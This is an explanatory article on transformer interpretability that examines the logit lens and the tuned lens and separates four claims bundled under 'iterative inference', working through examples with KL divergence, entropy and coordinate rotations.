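# The logit lens and the idea that transformer layers refine a guess step by step

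## Transformer layers and the claim that they refine a guess

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, which represent each token as a vector. The model turns a vector into word probabilities only after the last layer. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied that final step after every layer, a technique now known as the logit lens. Sensible words often appeared well before the last layer, and they tended to get closer to the model's final answer in later layers.

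This suggests that the model forms a rough guess early and the remaining layers improve it. Researchers call this view iterative inference, but the name covers at least four different claims, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of experiment.

### One position, from token to prediction

The largest GPT-2 model, the one nostalgebraist mostly used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. For each token in the text the model looks up one such vector, the embedding, and adds another that encodes the token's position. Call the result $h_0$. The first layer computes a new vector of 1,600 numbers from it and adds this to what was there, and every later layer does the same:

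$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state, the vector that enters layer $l$ at this position, and $F_l(h_l)$ is the update, the vector that the layer adds to it. The last hidden state is therefore the embedding plus 48 updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A layer cannot overwrite the stream, so it can remove information only by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added. The paper reports hints that some components do this.

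Each update has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, so $F_l$ also depends on hidden states that the formula leaves out. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 it runs after attention and uses the result, while in Pythia, a family of open models common in this research, the two parts run in parallel.

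After the last layer comes a normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each one by a learned factor. The unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into 50,257 scores, or logits. Softmax makes probabilities of them by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

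The word "unembedding" is a little misleading because it suggests simply reversing the embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a transformer with no layers, the best use of the two together would be to predict which token tends to follow the current one ("Obama" after "Barack"), rather than to return the same token.

Layers also apply normalisation, but where they apply it varies between models. In pre-norm models such as GPT-2, each layer normalises only the copy of the stream that it takes as input. Post-norm models such as BERT normalise the stream itself after each addition, so their hidden states are no longer plain sums. Most work on lenses concerns pre-norm models.

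Vectors can only be added if they have the same length, so every hidden state in GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers. The final normalisation and unembedding can therefore be applied to any of them, not just the last. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, a 2022 paper, describes this as treating a middle hidden state as if it were the output of the last layer.

The output map accepts a middle layer's vector, but the result need not make sense. nostalgebraist imagines a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer also rotates the vector by some arbitrary amount. The vector would still contain all the information, but the unembedding would turn it into gibberish until the end. Ordinary training does not rule this out, since it scores only the final output. (Rotating the whole stream together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not affect readability,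 because only the layers' orientation relative to one another matters.) So the readability of middle layers is an empirical finding about particular models.

A hidden state holds more than a prediction, so reading it out as words can miss a good deal. Later positions draw on it through attention. Elhage and colleagues also found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between layers.

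### Comparing two predictions

To say that one prediction is "closer" to another, researchers need a measure. Suppose the text runs "She poured the tea into the" and the vocabulary has four tokens. A lens reads one distribution from a middle layer, and the model's final output is another:

| Token | Middle layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| mug | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| pot | 1/4 | 1/8 |
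| sink | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. Both columns have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so the middle layer is as confident as the final output even though it favours a different word. A fall in entropy across layers shows growing confidence but doesn't measure agreement with the final output.

Agreement is what KL divergence measures:

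$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. With the final output as $p$ and the middle layer as $q$, the four terms are 1, −0.25, −0.125 and 0, which add up to 0.625 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.5 bits. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a distance, and nostalgebraist added a caution to the original post against reading a plot of it as a path through space whose segments have measurable lengths.

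Perplexity depends on the token that actually came next. The loss at each position is $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the correct token, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss over the text. If the text continued with "cup", the final output has a loss of 1 bit (perplexity 2) and the middle layer has a loss of 3 bits (perplexity 8). If it continued with "mug", the middle layer does better, with a perplexity of 2 against the final output's 4. A prediction can therefore move closer to the model's final output while giving the correct token a lower probability.

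### Where the idea of refinement came from

The idea is older than its use on language models. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, tried to explain why image classifiers built as residual networks mostly keep working when a layer is removed, as Veit and colleagues had just shown. Residual networks add each layer's output to its input, as transformers do. The result was surprising because, on the usual account of deep networks, each layer builds a new, more abstract representation from the one before, so removing a layer should ruin the output of every layer after it.

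Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of successive layers works on the same set of features, with the first layer giving a rough estimate and the rest improving it. In their formal version, a feature has some target value $A$ for a given image, and each layer's estimate $a_k$ should be right on average, $\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0$, so the updates average to zero.

They checked this on a 50-layer image network with 5,000 validation images. The mean error stayed near zero in three of the network's four sections but showed a visible bias in the last, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer within each section. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can observe $A$ and a test like this needs a stand-in, most naturally the output of the section's last layer. A series of random steps would show the same pattern when measured against that output,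 since fewer steps remain between each successive point and the end. The same concern applies to any measurement that takes the model's final state as its target.

Later retellings tend to leave out two points. Greff and colleagues proposed that layers refine features, not that a middle layer already holds a prediction. They also limited refinement to a stage, their term for a group of layers with vectors of the same size, and placed the jump to a new level of representation where the size changes. The size never changes in a transformer, so on a literal reading the whole stack would be a single stage. If there are several stages, the architecture does not mark where they begin.

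The other source is a model built to refine, introduced by Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues in *Universal Transformers* (2018). It replaces the stack of distinct layers with one block that runs repeatedly on its own output, using the same weights each time. Each pass revises the vector at every position, and in one version the model learns when to stop at each position. On a set of question-answering puzzles, this version averaged 2.3 passes per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three, though with a wide spread around each average. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) recounts new work on looped transformers since 2025.

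The way GPT-2's guesses settled layer by layer reminded nostalgebraist of Universal Transformers, which share weights across layers. Dehghani and colleagues introduced that design because they thought the standard transformer's fixed stack of different layers loses the bias towards learning iterative procedures. GPT-2 has that fixed stack, so if it refines a guess, it learned to do so without the bias that shared weights provide.

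### Four claims under one name

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe each layer as incrementally updating a latent prediction of the next token. In an appendix they support this view with two different kinds of experiment, one on the direction of the updates and one on deleting layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, define iterative inference by the direction of the updates, treat redundancy between layers as evidence for it, and then propose that models pass through four distinct stages. It is reasonable to connect update direction, layer redundancy and stages, since the ideas suggest one another, but they are separate claims.

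The convergence claim is that predictions decoded from successive layers approach the model's final output. Convergence at the last layer is guaranteed, because the logit lens there gives the model's actual output and the KL divergence between the two is zero. The open questions are whether the divergence falls gradually across layers and how early it gets close to zero.

The descent claim is that each update moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the prediction loss. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) formulated it this way for image networks in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. The loss is measured against the correct answer, which may differ from the model's final output.

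The interchangeability claim is that neighbouring layers do similar work, so deleting one or swapping two does little damage. The stage claim is that the layers fall into consecutive groups that do different kinds of work.

Convergence does not imply descent, as the teacup example shows when the next word is "mug". Real models can also converge without descent. Belrose and colleagues gave several models classification tasks with incorrect worked examples in the prompt. In three of the models, the accuracy of the decoded predictions peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. Accuracy is not the same as loss, but the later layers do not seem to have improved these predictions.

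Descent is also possible without convergence. In nostalgebraist's rotating model, every layer could bring the computation nearer to the right answer while the lens showed nonsense. Even without rotation, an update in 1,600 dimensions can reduce the loss very slightly while nearly all of its length lies in directions that don't contribute to that reduction.

Whether layers are interchangeable is a separate question from whether they refine a guess. Suppose a model does a long addition one digit per layer, starting from the right, and each layer needs the carry from the one before. The answer improves at every layer, but deleting a layer spoils the digits that follow. Now suppose instead that forty layers each write a little evidence into dimensions that the unembedding ignores, and the last layer converts the total into a prediction. Removing any one of the forty would do little harm, yet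 a lens that relies on the unembedding alone would not find a guess before the end. A layer that adds almost nothing is the easiest to remove, even though it does not refine a guess.

The stage claim is just as independent. A Universal Transformer could refine an answer over many passes without different passes doing different kinds of work. Conversely, a stage can occur without convergence, at least as measured by the logit lens. Lad and colleagues describe one in the first half of the network, where the model builds up features while the lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction.

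The claim that layers are interchangeable is also in tension with the claim that they work in stages. If every layer did much the same work, there would be no stages, and if every layer had its own job, swapping two would do severe damage. Greff and colleagues reconciled the claims by proposing that layers are "somewhat interchangeable" within a stage and that each new stage does new work. Jastrzębski and colleagues likewise found image networks whose lower blocks changed the representation heavily while the higher ones refined it. Experiments can test this compromise. Swapping distant layers should hurt more than swapping neighbours, and swapping neighbours should do more damage at the boundaries between stages. If it does not, one of the two claims has to be given up.

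The choice of decoder alone can change whether a model appears to work in stages. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six transformers that make predictions from tables of data. When they stopped one of these models after each layer and applied its own output decoder, performance jumped at particular layers, which looks like evidence of stages. When they read the same hidden states with a decoder trained separately for each layer, performance was already good in the early layers. This doesn't settle whether the model works in stages, because a trained decoder may do computation that the model leaves for later layers.

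The convergence claim cannot be stated without choosing a decoder, and the stage claim depends on one whenever its boundaries come from decoded predictions. Changing the decoding method could therefore change the evidence for either claim. Tests of descent and interchangeability need no lens, but they require assumptions about small steps and about what a network does when a layer is missing.

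## Reading middle layers with the model's own output map

Any hidden state in a transformer is the final one minus the updates still to come. The logits of a model with $L$ layers are therefore

$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)\,W_U$$

whichever middle layer $l$ one starts from. Belrose and colleagues derive the logit lens from this by setting the whole sum to zero:

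$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

Reading GPT-2 after its twelfth layer thus means leaving out 36 updates, which gives the output the model would produce if someone deleted those 36 layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, accurately describes this as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer, although the model always goes on to run the remaining layers.

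Setting the missing updates to zero is also only one option. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the unembedding is trained on states that include that vector, and a lens that leaves it out will skew its predictions in the same way for every text. Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason.

Some descriptions, including the survey's, omit the normalisation from the formula. Dividing a vector by its standard deviation changes how confident the prediction looks, but not which token ranks first. With two tokens, logits of 2 and 1 give the top token a probability of 0.73, while logits of 20 and 10 give it more than 0.999. Comparisons of confidence or KL divergence across layers therefore partly reflect how the normalisation scales each layer's vector.

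### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. For twenty consecutive tokens, nostalgebraist plotted the top guess at every second layer of the 48-layer model. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, though at some positions one of these phases was missing. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" before the model settled on a comma, but the correct token was "billion".

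A top guess is a crude summary of 50,257 probabilities, so nostalgebraist also tracked how highly each layer ranked the word the model finally chose. By the middle layers, that word was usually among the leading candidates, even where their order was still wrong. The post's evidence for smooth convergence comes from individual passages, not averages over a large body of text. Belrose and colleagues later described the convergence in GPT-2 as "roughly monotonic".

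The early layers looked much less like the input than nostalgebraist expected, and this was the most surprising result. The embedding decoded to the input token, but after a single layer the reading was already closer to the model's final output than to the input, and it moved smoothly from there. A natural expectation would be a gradual change from early layers that resemble the current word to late layers that resemble the next one. In the post, nostalgebraist speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", turning each word at once into a guess about the following word and then improving the guess. This might be efficient because GPT uses one stack of layers both to hold the current token and to produce the next, so every layer used for something resembling the current token leaves one fewer for the prediction.

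One of the post's examples fits this picture badly. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence in which "when people say plasma" refers to a state of matter, followed by a second sentence that broke off after "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word poorly at that position until the very last layers, even though the phrase before it repeats word for word. To copy a rare word, the model must have kept it somewhere, most likely at the position where it first occurred, in a form that later layers could retrieve. In another example, a text that repeated itself many times, the pattern became visible only in the upper half of the network. Both cases look more like late retrieval than gradual improvement of an early guess, at least through this lens.

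### Why the output map works on layers it never saw

nostalgebraist offers two reasons why hidden states might stay readable. The first is the residual connection. A layer whose weights are all zero passes its input through unchanged, so the vectors keep the same coordinates unless training finds some reason to change them. The second is weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. It favours spreading a change over many layers. If the size of an update is proportional to a layer's weight, one layer that makes a change of size 1 costs $1^2 = 1$, whereas ten layers that each make a tenth of the change cost $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$.

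The post's counterexample, a model that rotates the vector between layers, is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Ignore normalisation, and let the vocabulary consist of "cat", with direction (1, 0), "dog", with direction (0, 1), and "the", with direction (−1, −1). A token's logit is the dot product of its direction with the hidden state. Take the hidden state (1.0, 0.8) and rotate it by 90 degrees:

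| Hidden state | cat | dog | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| (−0.8, 1.0), after rotation | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The lens now assigns "dog" a higher probability than it had assigned "cat". A later layer can undo the rotation by adding (1.8, −0.2), and the model then outputs "cat" with probability 0.53. The lens is wrong here because it sets that later update to zero.

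Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also discourages rotating the hidden state and then turning it back. In the example, each of the two updates has a length of 1.81, compared with 1.28 for the hidden state itself, and together they don't lower the loss. Training could still favor a change of coordinates if it made some later computation easier and lowered the loss by more than it raised the penalty. The two reasons therefore make readable middle layers likely but not certain, and nostalgebraist noticed that they don't predict the sudden disappearance of the input after the first layer.

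### How suddenly the input disappears

Part of that suddenness came from the measurement. The original plots used the model's final output as the first distribution in the KL divergence and the layer's reading as the second. KL divergence in this direction becomes very large when the second distribution gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the first. GPT-2's embedding is an extreme case, because the lens reading there puts nearly all the probability on the input token repeating.

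In the teacup example, placed in GPT-2's full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the final output has an entropy of 1.75 bits. If a layer's reading puts nearly all its probability on the input token and $2^{-40}$ on each of the others, the divergence is $40 - 1.75 = 38.25$ bits. A uniform reading contains no information about the next word, yet its divergence is only $15.6 - 1.75$, or about 13.9 bits. A layer could therefore seem to move much closer to the final output merely by no longer favouring the input token.

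A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that divergence from the final output gave an incomplete picture, and with another reader suggested measuring from the input instead. nostalgebraist added those plots to the post. They still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The first "plasma" in the plasma text was preserved strikingly well, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them. However, "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract don't fit this guess well, because the model did not preserve them nearly as well on their first appearance. Three commas in the same passage also changed very differently across layers, so preservation depends on context as well as on the token.

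Another commenter found even the remaining jump unsurprising, because the embedding reflects a single word and the first layer is the first to mix in context from hundreds of others. This new information would explain a large change there, whatever "space" the model works in.

The direction of the effect also depends on the training objective. Some months before the blog post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had done essentially the same thing with BERT, a model trained to restore masked words. They fed it complete sentences, sent every layer's hidden states through its output layer, and counted how many input tokens were reproduced. In most of the BERT variants they tried, the middle layers reproduced more than 80 per cent of the tokens. For the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", layers 8 and 9 reproduced the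 input exactly, while layer 12, the last, garbled it slightly.

When BERT is given unmasked text, the correct output is the same as the input. A middle layer can therefore decode to almost the correct output without having refined anything, because the earlier layers barely changed the sentence. Kao and colleagues concluded that each layer changes the input little. They doubted that residual connections and normalisation could explain the result, because BERT-large has both and its early layers gave much lower accuracy than those of the smaller BERT-base.

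### Models that the lens reads badly

If residual connections and weight decay were enough, the logit lens should work on most transformers. In a 2021 notebook, nostalgebraist tried it on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, and got little useful information from the GPT-Neo family. The notebook proposed a variant that keeps the model's last layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{ext}}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big)\,W_U$$

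This skips only the layers between $l$ and the last one, whereas the original lens skips every layer after $l$. In the two-dimensional example, it would recover "cat" perfectly if the last layer undid the rotation, but would fail if the layer before it did. It also gives the last layer a kind of vector it never receives in normal operation, and part of the resulting guess may come from that layer itself.

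nostalgebraist's note on the notebook says that the variant helps dramatically with some models. Belrose and colleagues were less impressed. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, given an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced transformers, the extended lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. Their tuned lens, which passes the hidden state through a trained map first, found sensible predictions in earlier layers of the same model. So the early hidden states did contain information about the next word, and the logit lens missed it.

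The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M. Belrose and colleagues found that for these two models the lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This is nearly the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2, where even the early layers "almost never look like the input". BLOOM may work on its input for longer before it starts to predict, or its prediction may be growing in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output while the original embedding remains visible. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In either case, the GPT-2 evidence that first suggested the claim about "predictive space" does not show that the claim holds for transformers in general.

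Researchers now tend to use the lens with some caution. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose which script to write in, notes that the readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers and analyses only the last ten, where romanised word fragments are visible by eye. This is a sensible way to find out whether such fragments occur at all, but it would be a poor test of convergence, because it keeps the layers with the fewest updates left and drops those that could have provided evidence against convergence.

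*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the lens to looped transformers after each pass through the block. There is more reason to trust the lens here, because the vector it reads always comes straight from the same final layer that feeds the output map in normal use. The tasks are also controlled so that each correct intermediate value is a word in the vocabulary, which lets the researchers look up its probability directly. The paper still treats a high probability only as a sign that the hidden state lines up with that value, not as evidence that later computation uses it. Barez and colleagues make the same objection to the lens in general, calling it correlational. The plasma example shows the converse problem, because the model evidently used a word that the lens ranked low.

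### Predictable errors and the belief-updating argument

The lens can also mislead in models where its guesses look reasonable. Belrose and colleagues tested whether its errors cancel out over many texts. They averaged the probability the lens gave each vocabulary word over all positions in a dataset, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of averages. They call a lens unbiased if this divergence is zero, meaning that each word has the same average probability under the lens as in the final output.

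For GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the last layer kept, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. The contrast is starker than it might be because both Pythia models learned from the same collection of text, and any trained model learns how common each word is. But 4 bits is still a large bias, because it means the lens typically gives the words the model predicts about a sixteenth of the average probability they should have. Averaging could not have created this gap, since the divergence between two averages is never greater than the average divergence at individual positions. Individual readings are therefore off by at least this much on average.

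Belrose and colleagues argue that a bias of this kind rules out reading a prediction trajectory as a series of beliefs that the model updates on new evidence. A rational agent should not be able to foresee which way its own beliefs will move. If it expects to raise its estimate of the chance of rain, it should raise it now. Someone who can foresee the direction can also profit by betting. Suppose the lens, averaged over all positions, gives "the" a probability of 1 per cent at some layer, but the word comes next 6 per cent of the time. At every position, a gambler buys a ticket that pays a dollar if the next word is "the", at a price in dollars equal to the lens's probability. The tickets cost one cent each on average and return six.

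The argument holds, but it only rules out the combination of two assumptions, that the lens reports the model's beliefs correctly and that the model revises those beliefs rationally. Bias shows that at least one is false, but not which. In the "cat" and "dog" example, suppose the later layers always add (0, 0.5). From the hidden state (1.0, 0.8), the lens gives "cat" a probability of 0.53, while the model's final output gives "dog" 0.57. The lens will underrate "dog" in every text, entirely because it leaves out a constant that the model could rely on. Belrose and colleagues found that their trained lens had much lower bias, which suggests that a good part of the 4 to 5 bits came from the logit lens rather than from GPT-Neo.

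An unbiased trajectory also would not show rational updating, because zero bias is only a minimal requirement for rational beliefs. For example, if half of all texts make "rain" 90 per cent likely and the other half make it 10 per cent likely, a lens could swap the two probabilities and still give "rain" the correct average of 50 per cent. Its bias would be zero, but anyone who looked at the texts could win on average by betting against its predictions.

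It is also unclear what would count as evidence, since the whole text is available before the first layer runs. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, which is a little like receiving evidence, but much of what later layers add is computation on information already there. Computation can improve an answer in an entirely predictable direction. Newton's method for the square root of 2, started at 2, gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each step predictably lowers the estimate and makes it more accurate. A biased trajectory is therefore compatible with the convergence claim, and even with descent. Greff and colleagues required the estimates in their image networks to be right on average, so Newton's method would not count as refinement under their stricter definition, but the everyday idea of improving a guess does not include that condition.

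### Whether GPT-2 was a lucky first choice

GPT-2 embeds tokens with a matrix and unembeds them with the transpose of the same matrix, a practice known as weight tying. A reader of the 2020 post doubted this because a popular reimplementation gives the two matrices separate names, but nostalgebraist confirmed it from OpenAI's code. Weight tying may explain the lens's early success, because if the residual stream begins and ends in the same coordinates, the vectors in the middle layers are less likely to leave them.

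Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input vector with its output vector in models without tying. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. In either model, the unembedding would probably not map a token's embedding back to that token. This suggests that the lens decoded GPT-2's embedding as the input token mostly because GPT-2 ties its matrices.

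Tying may help explain why the lens stops returning the input token so early in GPT-2. With one shared matrix, and again ignoring normalisation, the embedding alone gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", since both scores are the dot product of the same two vectors. It usually gives the highest score to a repeat of the current token, which is a bad prediction in most text. Because the embedding stays in the running sum, some layer has to cancel or outweigh it before the output. This doesn't have to happen in the first layer. If it happened later in a tied model, the lens would keep returning the input token, as it does for BLOOM and OPT-125M.

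Tying does not explain well why the lens works. GPT-Neo-2.7B also ties its matrices, yet the lens did very badly on it. Lopardo and colleagues also compared two OLMo-1B models, one tied and one untied, by training a tuned lens on each and measuring how far its predictions were from the final output. At the input layer, the tied model was about 9.2 bits away, against 7.0 for the untied one, the opposite of what we would expect if sharing a matrix brought the early layers closer to the output. The gap narrowed only gradually over the early layers. They found the same pattern when they compared GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B, and a tied Qwen3 model with a larger untied one.

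Their explanation is that the output side influences the shared matrix more than the input side does. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70 per cent of the training signal that reached the matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from its use as an unembedding. The finished tied matrix also resembled an untied model's output vectors more than its input vectors (0.72 against 0.53, after the best linear alignment). The early layers therefore start from vectors that training shaped mainly for predicting the next token.

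The OLMo comparison is also limited because it has only one training run of each kind, and the two runs used different versions of the training data. More importantly for GPT-2, the comparison used a tuned lens, which measures what a trained map can recover from a hidden state, not what the bare unembedding shows. Running the untrained logit lens on both OLMo models would test the idea more directly. Lopardo and colleagues chose the tuned lens because the logit lens assumes that middle layers share the final layer's coordinates, which they often do not.

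## Reading middle layers with a trained translator

The tuned lens drops the logit lens's assumption that middle layers share the final layer's coordinates. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained a small map for each layer, called a translator, which converts a hidden state into the final layer's coordinates so that the unembedding can decode it. The readings are much better than those of the logit lens, but the translator's training objective can also shape them.

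### A constant and a change of coordinates

Belrose and colleagues first replace the zero that the logit lens uses for the missing updates with a constant vector $b_l$, learned separately for each layer. In the earlier example, the later layers always added (0, 0.5), so a lens with $b_l = (0, 0.5)$ gives exactly the model's probabilities.

A constant can't undo a rotation, because each hidden state then needs a different correction. Belrose and colleagues therefore added a matrix $A_l$:

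$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W_U$$

In the two-dimensional model that rotated its vectors by 90 degrees, the right matrix is

$$A_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns (−0.8, 1.0) back into (1.0, 0.8), and it does the same for every other vector that the layer rotated.

GPT-2's vectors have 1,600 numbers, so each translator matrix has 2.56 million entries. A new unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million entries per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training an unembedding took more steps and larger batches than training a translator, and often resulted in worse perplexity.

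A translator can rotate, stretch and shift a vector or ignore some of its directions, but it can't multiply one part of the vector by another. This limits how much of the later layers' computation the translator can do by itself.

### Training against the model's own output

To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues ran the whole model on ordinary text and adjusted each one to bring its reading as close as possible to the final output:

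$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(p_x\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_x$ is the model's final distribution for text $x$, which the translator is trained to match. If the target were the actual next word, the translator could learn facts about language that the model never learned. Imitating the model discourages this. But a translator at layer 5 can still perform a step that the model doesn't take until layer 20, if the step is close to linear. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

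Each translator starts with the identity matrix and a constant of zero, so before training the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. Where possible, Belrose and colleagues took the text from the validation portion of the model's own pretraining data, and they tested the lenses on a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens.

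In the Pythia models and the related GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less from model to model. It also produced sensible predictions for BLOOM, where the logit lens had failed, whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried the tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV, two language models that carry a compressed memory along the text instead of using attention. Their layers, like a transformer's, add updates to a running sum. The tuned lens again beat the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

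Because training starts from the logit lens and lowers the KL divergence, some improvement was almost certain, and only its size was in doubt. The tuned lens's much lower bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B also follows largely from the objective. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to token $v$'s logit is $q(v) - p(v)$, where $q$ is the decoder's distribution and $p$ the model's. If a decoder had a separate adjustable constant for every token's logit, this difference would average zero over the training texts at the best setting of the constants. Belrose and colleagues define an unbiased lens by exactly this condition. The tuned lens meets it only roughly, because its constant has as many numbers as the hidden state, rather than one per token, and passes through the normalisation. Low bias therefore shows that training worked, but is little evidence of what the middle layers contain.

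### How the coordinates drift

Belrose and colleagues justified the change of coordinates by comparing the hidden states of different layers in Pythia 12B. A layer's covariance matrix records how much its hidden states vary along each dimension and which dimensions vary together. To compare two layers, they treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale. Two dimensions that appear at layer 4 initially dominated the result because they varied far more than the rest. After they removed those two, similarity fell smoothly as layers got farther apart. They call this gradual change in how layers represent the same features representational drift. The last layer often differed sharply from those just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it applies the last layer's output map at every layer.

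Covariance is indirect evidence for this. If hidden states were spread equally in all directions, rotating them by 90 degrees would leave the covariance unchanged but ruin the logit lens. A layer can also change the covariance by writing new information into unused dimensions, without moving the information already there.

A more direct test applies a translator trained for one layer to another layer. Belrose and colleagues measured the transfer penalty, which is how much the cross-entropy loss rises compared with the layer the translator was trained on. In Pythia 12B, penalties were low overall and lowest between nearby layers. They also tended to be lower between layers with more similar covariances, with a Spearman correlation (which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1) of −0.78. Transfer was worse from a layer with the two unusual dimensions to a layer without them than in the opposite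 direction.

So neighbouring layers mostly share coordinates, as we would expect if each adds a modest update to a common sum. Two layers can still compute entirely different things in the same coordinates, so sharing them doesn't make the layers interchangeable.

Translators also work on further-trained versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues trained one set on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it. On general text, these translators' predictions diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself. The increase per token is larger, because an English token usually covers several bytes. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference. Chat training therefore seems to have left the coordinates of the model's internal representations largely unchanged.

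### Whether the model uses the same directions

A lens can predict well by relying on features that merely accompany the ones the model uses. Suppose a hidden state encodes both that a text is in French and that it contains accented letters. The lens could use the accents to predict French words even if every later layer ignored them. Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction to test for this. It finds the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's predictions, then checks whether they also affect the model's.

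The influence of a direction $v$ on a decoder $f$ is the average change in its output when that direction stops carrying information:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big]$$

The function $r$ replaces the hidden state's component along $v$ with its average over a dataset. Setting the component to zero instead can be misleading. If it were always near 10, zeroing it could change the output a lot, even though a component that never varies can't distinguish one text from another. The method searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then erased each direction from the model's own hidden states and let the remaining layers run.

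At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction affected the lens a great deal and the model only a little, so at this layer the lens was not relying on information that the model doesn't use. But the search starts from the lens, so it can't be expected to find directions that only the model uses. Such directions probably exist, since erasing even the directions with the least effect on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

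The test also doesn't show that the layer already holds the prediction the lens reads from it. Suppose a direction in the layer marks the country under discussion as France. The translator might translate this directly into "Paris", while the model looks up the capital ten layers later. Erasing the direction would hurt both predictions, so the correlation would be high even though the model had not yet computed "Paris" at that layer.

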